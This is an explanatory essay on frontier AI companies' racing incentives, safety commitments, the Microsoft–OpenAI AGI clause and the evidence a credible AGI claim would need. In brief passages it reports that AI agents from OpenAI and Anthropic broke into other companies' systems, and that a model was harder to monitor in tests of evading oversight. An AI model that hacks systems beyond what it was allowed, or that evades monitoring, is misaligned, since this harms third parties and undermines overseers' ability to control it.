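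As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable. At s = 0.5, a further cut gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and costs 0.005, so neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both had stayed at total safety. The general formula for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability is:

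s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is larger than 1

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% risk of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

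In one model of the race, adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it probably won't build. The race is safer when winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

The risk is higher in every row when teams know more about each other's capability. When all teams know everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead at e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Teams that don't know how close the race is don't have this reason to cut safety so far. The AI companies are closer to the informed case, because public rankings show within days who is ahead and by how little.

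Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging. A shareholding has a similar but weaker effect. If Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic lowers Google's enmity to 0.863 while Anthropic's stays at 1, the risk in the table's first race falls from 50% to about 45%, assuming neither team knows its own or the other's capability.

### Where the model does not fit the companies

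In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Companies that are behind in the race could have such accidents too, so their caution matters more than the model implies.

The model also assumes that whoever finishes first wins everything. So far the labs have overtaken one another many times, and those that fell behind have kept their customers. That should reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, unless being ahead starts to help a lab get further ahead.

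Safety and speed do not always conflict. Training on human preferences made OpenAI's models both better behaved and more useful, and businesses pay for systems they can trust. Safety and speed do conflict when precautions take time, such as months of testing before a release, or restrict what a model may do for paying customers.

The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing the others' choices. Real companies watch each other for years and can make promises that depend on what their rivals do. This makes cooperation easier than in the model, but it also lets a company cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

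The model is therefore more useful for working out which changes would make companies more or less careful, and how having an older business affects a company's caution, than for predicting what will happen. The percentages in the table are not forecasts.

### What each kind of company has to lose

An incumbent should be more careful because it has more to lose. Suppose Google's existing businesses are worth 1 and winning the race would add another 1. Google then has 2 if it wins, 1 if a rival wins and 0 after a disaster that destroys the company. If we rescale these values so that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.5, so e = 0.5. The third row of the table shows that two such companies would choose total safety if neither knew its own capability or the other's.

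A dedicated lab that loses everything if it comes second has e = 1. In a race between one such lab and one incumbent, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster is about 28%. The lab wins about 60% of the time because it takes fewer precautions. A careful incumbent reduces the risk, but its caution also makes it less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions count.

This argument assumes that Google's older business would survive losing the race but not a disaster. Both parts are doubtful. If a rival's AI replaced search, Google would lose its old income as well as the race, and e would rise towards 1. If an accident led only to a fine and some bad publicity, Google could absorb the cost more easily than a start-up could.

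Shareholders and product managers also push incumbents to move quickly. After holding LaMDA back on safety grounds, Google announced a chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking an international commitment to report on its safety tests.

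Dedicated labs have missions meant to restrain them. OpenAI's non-profit parent has a legal duty to its mission, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its stated purpose against profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as sales.

The labs also need revenue more urgently than the incumbents, because OpenAI has losses to cover and Anthropic has committed to buying compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some safety testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had months. Neither kind of company is clearly safer in theory, so a better test is whether they have kept the promises they made before the pressure grew.

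### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders asked for a ban on military use of its technology and for an ethics board. Google agreed to both, but never said who sat on the board. The magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks in 2021. It kept paying for DeepMind's research, but oversight went to a review council made up mostly of Google executives.

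The limit on military work did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its company-wide promise not to develop AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply Gemini for classified military work. Google has published a safety framework for its frontier models, and DeepMind's leaders may still influence how the company uses AI. But they cannot refuse the parent company, which sets their budget and can change who runs the lab, as it did in August 2026.

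### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Of all these companies, OpenAI has offered the most direct remedy for a race. Its 2018 Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model, this would reduce the number of teams and bring the enmity between them close to zero.

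The Charter's promise is difficult to enforce because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. If OpenAI accepted Shane Legg's 65% estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 as Google's chance of success, that would seem to satisfy the time limit, but Legg's definition is much less demanding than the Charter's. OpenAI could also say that Google doesn't share its values. OpenAI has continued to compete with both Google and Anthropic.

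Two episodes suggest that OpenAI would find it hard to keep such a promise. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to overrule the business, but could not use it without losing most of the staff. In July 2023 OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling very capable AI, but it dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

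OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some delays. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the company halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

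Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Time reported that, under this version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for improving safety.

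Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. The racing model offers mixed support for that argument. If one team visibly commits to total safety in the first race in the table, where capabilities are unknown, its rival needs only a small cut in safety to gain an advantage. The rival therefore chooses a safety level of about 0.82 and wins two thirds of the time. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and even the team that made the commitment has a better expected payoff.

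With five teams, the same promise lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four still race each other. Kaplan's argument is therefore much stronger when several competitors are close behind, as they were for Anthropic in February.

The new conditions have since become relevant. Anthropic has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much of the time since June, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Neither METR's October assessment nor Anthropic's record-setting November model gave any sign of a slowdown, though one might take months to appear in finished models.

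On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

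In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's essay. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's defence is that refusing to build the technology would leave it to authoritarian governments. That is a stronger reason for Anthropic to stay near the front than to set the pace.

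Anthropic has given up some sales for safety. According to Fortune (2026), it first offered its Mythos model only to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies, then added another 150 organisations in June. Restricting access in this way does not slow the development of the next model.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can check each other's work. In August 2025 they published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Early in 2026 they discussed making this a binding arrangement. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays The Information's reporting, reports that each lab would get access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

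Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the two labs' deal reached the contract stage before they abandoned it "for unknown reasons". As far as anyone has reported, they never signed it. Ehsan suggests some obstacles. A tester could use the answers it collected to train a competing model, and a rival's written warning would be damaging evidence if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm.

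Because of the second obstacle, a company would find such warnings expensive to ignore, which could make them effective but might also lead its lawyers to prefer not to receive them. Even a signed agreement would have exposed problems only after release, because it did not cover models still in development.

### Comparative safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire, which some companies did not return. Eight outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale similar to an American university's, where 4 is an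 A.

| Company | Kind of company at the time | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dedicated lab | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Dedicated lab | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Platform company | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Dedicated lab | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Dedicated lab | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Platform company | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Dedicated lab | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Platform company | D− | 0.98 |

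The five dedicated labs have an average grade of 1.66, and the three platform companies average 1.39. This difference is much smaller than the range within either group, so the kind of company that owns a lab is a poor guide to its grade. The three companies that have led the Epoch Capabilities Index also have the three best grades, which is some evidence against the idea that the least careful company wins.

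The index mainly measures policies and disclosure, which are easier to observe than how a company behaves when a precaution would delay an important release. It rewards firms that publish a lot, and the experts' judgements are partly subjective. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The grades also predate Anthropic's change of policy and the hacking incidents of 2026.

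### The attempt to slow down together

Amodei's September essay called for the joint restraint that the racing model supports. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

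Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on how fast they develop AI. Amodei thought certain safety discussions would need a narrow legal waiver, while Lehane said that coordination on safety did not need one. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance.

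A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the proposal had become part of a defence bill but was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. As described, it would let companies share warnings about a dangerous model, but probably not agree to train the next one more slowly.

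### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" on 14 September. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg drafted it. The companies promised to monitor and control their AI systems, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to review the results. They also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

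The one-page accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. In December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own staff team watching for safety problems in its models |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
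| End of December 2026 | A published plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those safeguards, already in force |
| End of January 2027 | A first check on compliance by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) |

These duties are the same for incumbents and dedicated labs. This avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's old promise, because no signatory has to accept a burden that the others escape. But each company sets its own minimum standards, and under the last item it commits only to "aim" for a meeting. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

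Board committees may be weak at companies whose founders control the votes, such as Meta and Anthropic. An independent director can object to a release but may not be able to stop one that the founders want.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although their leaders attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord. Both had joined earlier voluntary commitments in July 2023, which included security testing partly by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Two of the largest owners of AI chips, both developing their own models, are therefore outside the accord, as are the Chinese companies.

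The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and Trump has said he will never stifle AI's growth. The accord's effect on safety will depend mostly on what the auditors are allowed to examine and whether a bad finding can delay a release. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits. Since flagship models change every few months, an auditor hired in December could still be examining one model when the company releases the next.

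## What a first credible claim would involve

The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors to examine how well each company controls its models, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a model amounts to AGI. Several people have declared that AGI exists, and the gaps in their claims are a good guide to what a convincing one would need.

### Claims that AGI already exists

In February 2026, Nature published the most carefully argued claim, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which answers yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Nature invited the comment, which grew out of about a year of discussion among the four, according to Erika Johnson's account for their university.

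*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, excerpted in Briefly, counts a system as generally intelligent if it is competent in many fields, with reasonable depth in each, as people are. The system doesn't have to be perfect or resemble a human mind. The evidence includes a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The article also cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with new proofs. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that such systems exist "by reasonable standards".

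*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosopher's blog, objects that the argument treats general intelligence and AGI as the same. A chatbot can be general, in that it isn't limited to one kind of task, and still fall far short of AI companies' definitions of AGI. The comment also covers current models as a class and sets no threshold, so even readers who accept it could not use it to name a winner of the race.

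Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has declared AGI twice. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, he said "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman had asked about an AI that could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang thought the company would not have to last. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he replied, according to the notes in *From Jensen Huang*. His evidence was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He thought an agent might run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia. TechSpot pointed out that he also conceded AI might not yet match human ability. Kahn (2026) answered in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that nobody agrees on what the term means and that recent research papers had found AGI had not arrived.

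OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to a company announcement when he ended the 3 September press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

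Reporters disagreed about which definition he had in mind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's test of economically valuable work, while Constantin used OpenAI's looser phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read the remark as a historical judgement, like dating the start of the smartphone era, rather than a report that a model had passed a test. Australian specialists disputed the remark in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

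Three days later Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot notes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that he tied the news to the 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to follow. Less than two weeks earlier he had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared both men's statements with the published evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. Many of the other tests that researchers have proposed had not been run on it.

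Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did define AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), as an AI that can match the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He gave Anthropic's model a series of difficult jobs before its release and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, with gaps that had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. His claim is the most informative of these and the only one that doesn't declare that AGI has been achieved.

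### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The only formal procedure for declaring AGI was part of a commercial contract. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that Microsoft's rights would end at AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that point. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025).

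The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over money, so the companies adopted a financial one. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was more specific but, as Hendrycks and colleagues objected, a narrow product can also earn billions. The test also required only that the systems be able to generate the profit, so OpenAI could have tried to meet it with a forecast.

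In October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The table shows what depended on the panel's decision.

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive | Continues until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud | Through any cloud |
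| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | In force until 2030 at the latest | End |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue | End |
| Limit on the compute Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Applies | Ends |

The payments were 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, the payments would be about $2 billion a quarter, based on revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to declare AGI early. Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out, although it also had a smaller reason to agree, shown in the last row of the table.

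These stakes would have made any announcement hard to believe. Outsiders would have suspected that OpenAI was declaring AGI to escape its contract with Microsoft, or that Microsoft was disputing the claim to preserve it. OpenAI's silence would have been weak evidence that it lacked AGI, because it might have been holding back a declaration as a bargaining threat. The panel could have helped, but the companies never announced who would choose its members, what definition they would apply or how much evidence they would see. If the two companies had appointed and briefed the panel in private, its work would have been closer to commercial arbitration than to scientific review.

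In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they revised the agreement again and made OpenAI's capped payments, which run to 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect. In September, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

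There are no reports of a claim reaching the panel. With the clause gone, OpenAI has less reason to distort a declaration, but no one is required to check one. Brockman made his remark four months after the April revision. A year earlier, when the clause still applied, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have stopped him.

### The definition and the tests

A company that claims to have built AGI should have published its definition before running the tests. Otherwise it can look at its results and pick a definition that fits them. Suppose eight definitions are in circulation, and a system that isn't AGI has a 10% chance of meeting each one by luck. If those chances are independent, a company that chooses afterwards has a 57% chance of finding at least one definition its system meets (1 − 0.9^8).

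The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of a target that people set early. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, calling the hypothesis the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Nobody could therefore suggest that Anthropic had solved an easy problem and then called it important.

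The claim should also name one system, which should stay unchanged during testing. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result within days of Brockman's remark, but a stronger internal model found the proof, as the AGI Society pointed out, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The combined best results of several models show what a company has achieved, but they don't show that any one of its systems is general.

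The tests need to be new, because developers quickly learn to beat familiar ones. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In May 2026 the better of two leading models scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September Astra had scored 99.9% in one of two set-ups. R&D World reported that the non-profit behind the test does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the test's environments are bounded and predictable while real life is open-ended.

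The tests also have to cover every ability in the definition, and a missing result should count as a failure. Otherwise, a company could pass by leaving out its model's weak points. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a simpler test of breadth. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Ten tasks are few enough for a developer to train on one by one, so a judge would need a larger supply and have to keep it secret.

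### Reliability, long tasks and learning

Testers should report how often a system succeeds, as well as the best it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* found large gaps between the two. Establishing reliability takes a lot of testing. For example, testers would need 299 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

Short questions can't show whether a system can do a job, so some of the tasks should last for weeks and end in a result that somebody wanted. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about coming projects. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of business students. But he stopped before the model ran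 the business because he feared it would take customers' money and give them poor value. He therefore never learned whether the model could run the business.

A second experiment suggests why the ending matters. Mollick had the same model rebuild a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. A person who checks the work every hour can unintentionally hide this weakness.

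The system should also have to learn something that was not in its training data, since a model that has read most of the internet can pass many tests from memory. ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of learning by counting the actions a player needs. Astra used fewer than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so by turning each environment into a compact set of logical rules. This is impressive, but the learning took place within one session. To test long-term retention, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero, testers would have to teach the system a skill, let it do other work for a month and then test the skill again.

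### Set-up, cost and human help

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on the software around the model. On the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost about $26,000. With an adapter that preserved its internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, which is 34 points higher than its score on the standard set-up at full effort.

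Many reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model had scored on the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake too. Using the adapter was not cheating, since customers can use similar software, but readers need to know about it to compare the scores fairly.

Cost matters because most definitions compare the system with a worker, and nobody would hire a worker at any price. The useful figure is the cost of each correct result, including the cost of finding out which results are correct:

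cost per correct result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

If an attempt costs $100, a check costs $200 and the system succeeds half the time, each correct result costs $600 on average. A skilled person who charges $500 is cheaper, although it would be accurate to write in a headline that an AI attempt costs a fifth as much.

A claim should also list what people did, because hidden help makes a system look more independent than it is. Anyone judging November's mathematical results under OpenAI's Charter, for example, would have to consider the human direction that VentureBeat reported. The simplest disclosure is a log of every human message, correction and restart.

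### Outside testers, replication and a judge

Outsiders need access to the system, because a company that runs its own tests can choose which ones to publish. They should be able to use it without the safety filters that stop public models from attempting some tasks, or they may mistake a refusal for an inability. They should also see its reasoning to check that it didn't find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring. That check is getting weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

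A second team should then repeat the work with different tasks, since one team can make a mistake or get lucky. The Riemann proof sets a high standard for independent checking. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people ran the check and volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day.

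Claims about AGI will be much harder to verify than a proof, which can be checked on another computer without Claude's help. A test of a closed model can be repeated only if its developer keeps the model available and unchanged. People can also disagree about whether a legal contract or a business plan is good, so testers would need several independent graders who don't know which work came from a machine.

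Finally, before the tests start, the company should name a body outside the company to judge the results. Otherwise the company will decide its own case, or each newspaper will reach its own conclusion. Neither the American nor the European government review determines whether a model is AGI. Constantin notes that the American review of new models before release is voluntary and that the framework disclaims any power to approve them. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

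Some outside groups could do parts of the job. METR has experience examining a lab's confidential data, and ARC Prize can test how fast a system learns. Neither covers every ability or has the authority to settle a dispute. A workable panel might include testers like these, psychologists who know how to measure human performance, and people from ordinary occupations. Its members should hold no shares in any of the companies, and its fee should not depend on the result. The October 2025 contract came closest to creating such a body, but that body would serve two clients instead of the public.

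### Two invented claims

Suppose that in 2027 Google announces that an internal model it considers too dangerous to release has reached the Competent level of DeepMind's own grid. In the same month, a dedicated lab that plans to sell shares six weeks later declares that the model its customers already use is AGI. The table applies the nine requirements to these invented claims.

| Requirement | Google's internal model | The lab's released model |
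|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed in advance | Published in 2023, but Google chose the tasks and pass mark later | First appears in the announcement |
| Unseen tests of all abilities | Private tests of every ability, written by Google | Public tests, mostly of coding and office work |
| Consistency | 16 attempts at each task | Best of four attempts |
| Long real tasks | Three-month projects inside Google | A few customers' successes |
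| Learning something new | Tested over several weeks | Not tested |
| Cost and human help | Secret | Price public, human help unknown |
| Outside access | None | Anyone can pay for it, with safety filters on |
| Replication | Impossible | Possible for most results |
| Named judge | Google DeepMind | None |

Google has collected better evidence than the lab and may well be right, but outsiders have to take its word for all of it. A careful reader could conclude only that Google believes it has AGI. The lab's case is weak, but outsiders could test its claim immediately, and within days users would probably find an ordinary task that the model can't do. If they searched for months and found none, that would be better evidence than anything in the lab's announcement.

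Google could make its claim credible without releasing the model. It could invite an outside panel to its offices to test the model on sealed tasks and publish the scores. The lab would need to run the missing tests and, most importantly, wait for a verdict before selling its shares.

### Motives to announce, delay or deny

A share sale gives a lab a direct reason to announce that it has reached AGI. If it plans to raise $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in its November 2026 listing, a 5% higher price is worth $4 billion. Suppose a failed claim would later cost the lab the same amount in lawsuits and lost trust, and let p be the chance that the claim survives checking. If the check comes before the sale, the lab should announce only if its expected gain in billions, 4p, exceeds its expected loss, 4(1 − p), which requires p above 50%. If the check comes after the sale, the lab collects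 the $4 billion either way and its expected loss is still 4(1 − p), so it gains on average even if the claim is very unlikely to survive.

American securities law, however, encourages vagueness, because investors can sue over false statements of fact in the documents for a share sale, while a vague opinion is much harder to challenge in court. Lawyers for a lab close to a sale would therefore be most wary of statements that can be checked, and the lab might prefer to talk about an "era" or let an executive give a personal view.

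Motives matter less when outsiders can check the evidence. Linford (2026) recorded in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that Anthropic's Riemann proof came out in the same week as the company's stock market debut. There is no sign that Anthropic timed the release to help its shares, and the proof would be correct even if it had.

Google's motives are more mixed. After the 12.64% fall in Alphabet's shares in October 2026, claiming AGI would help Google justify its spending on data centres and might persuade researchers to stay. But Google doesn't depend on a single share sale, and it could gain more by waiting. Rivals would learn from an announcement that Google's approach works, and they were quick to follow OpenAI's o1. If Google kept the model secret, DeepMind could use it to develop a successor while competitors had nothing to copy. Google might also fear that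 politicians and competition authorities would want to control a system it had called AGI.

A company could deny having AGI if admitting it would bring unwelcome duties. OpenAI's Charter includes a promise to help a rival that depends on how close the rival is to AGI, so OpenAI would have a reason to dispute a claim by Google. A company with its own safety rules for very capable systems has a similar reason to doubt that its model has reached the threshold. Denial is easy while definitions of AGI stay loose, since a company can always point to something its model does badly.

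Outsiders would have to look for costly actions that only make sense if the company has a very strong model. If Google had AGI in secret, it might stop renting chips to Anthropic and give them to DeepMind, losing billions of dollars in revenue. It might also hire fewer researchers while releasing better models. These signs would be ambiguous, since a chip shortage could also cause some of them, but they would be harder to fake than a press release.

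### Whether there will be a single first moment

The record of ARC-AGI-3 casts doubt on the assumption above that one company will reach the threshold at a particular time. Astra reached 99.9% with its adapter on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize lists later scores of 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon a day later and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Three companies came close to a perfect score within ten weeks of one another, six months after the best models scored almost nothing.

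Checking a claim can take long enough for rivals to catch up, so the first company to receive a verdict may not be the first to have built the system. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. A panel that started on the day Astra launched and took the same time would have reported on 19 November. By then both of OpenAI's main rivals would have had similar scores, and OpenAI would have replaced the model being examined.

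Abilities also arrive at different times. Suppose Lab A reaches the human level on nine abilities in January and on the tenth in December, while Lab B reaches it on all ten in September. Historians could reasonably name Lab A as first if their definition requires most of the abilities, or Lab B if it requires all of them. Mollick's "jagged" AGI describes models in Lab A's position, far ahead of most experts in some parts of a job and behind them in others.

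One reply is that societies often draw useful lines through gradual changes. The law needs an age, such as 18, at which people can sign contracts, even though they mature gradually. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A declared threshold for AGI could work the same way and might draw public attention to a change that people would otherwise notice too late.

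The history of the Microsoft clause counts against using AGI as the trigger. The two companies had strong reasons to define the term precisely, but they tried a general description, a profit figure and a panel before settling for a date and a spending cap. Each premature declaration also makes the public more likely to ignore the next one, and Musser complains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has already slipped.

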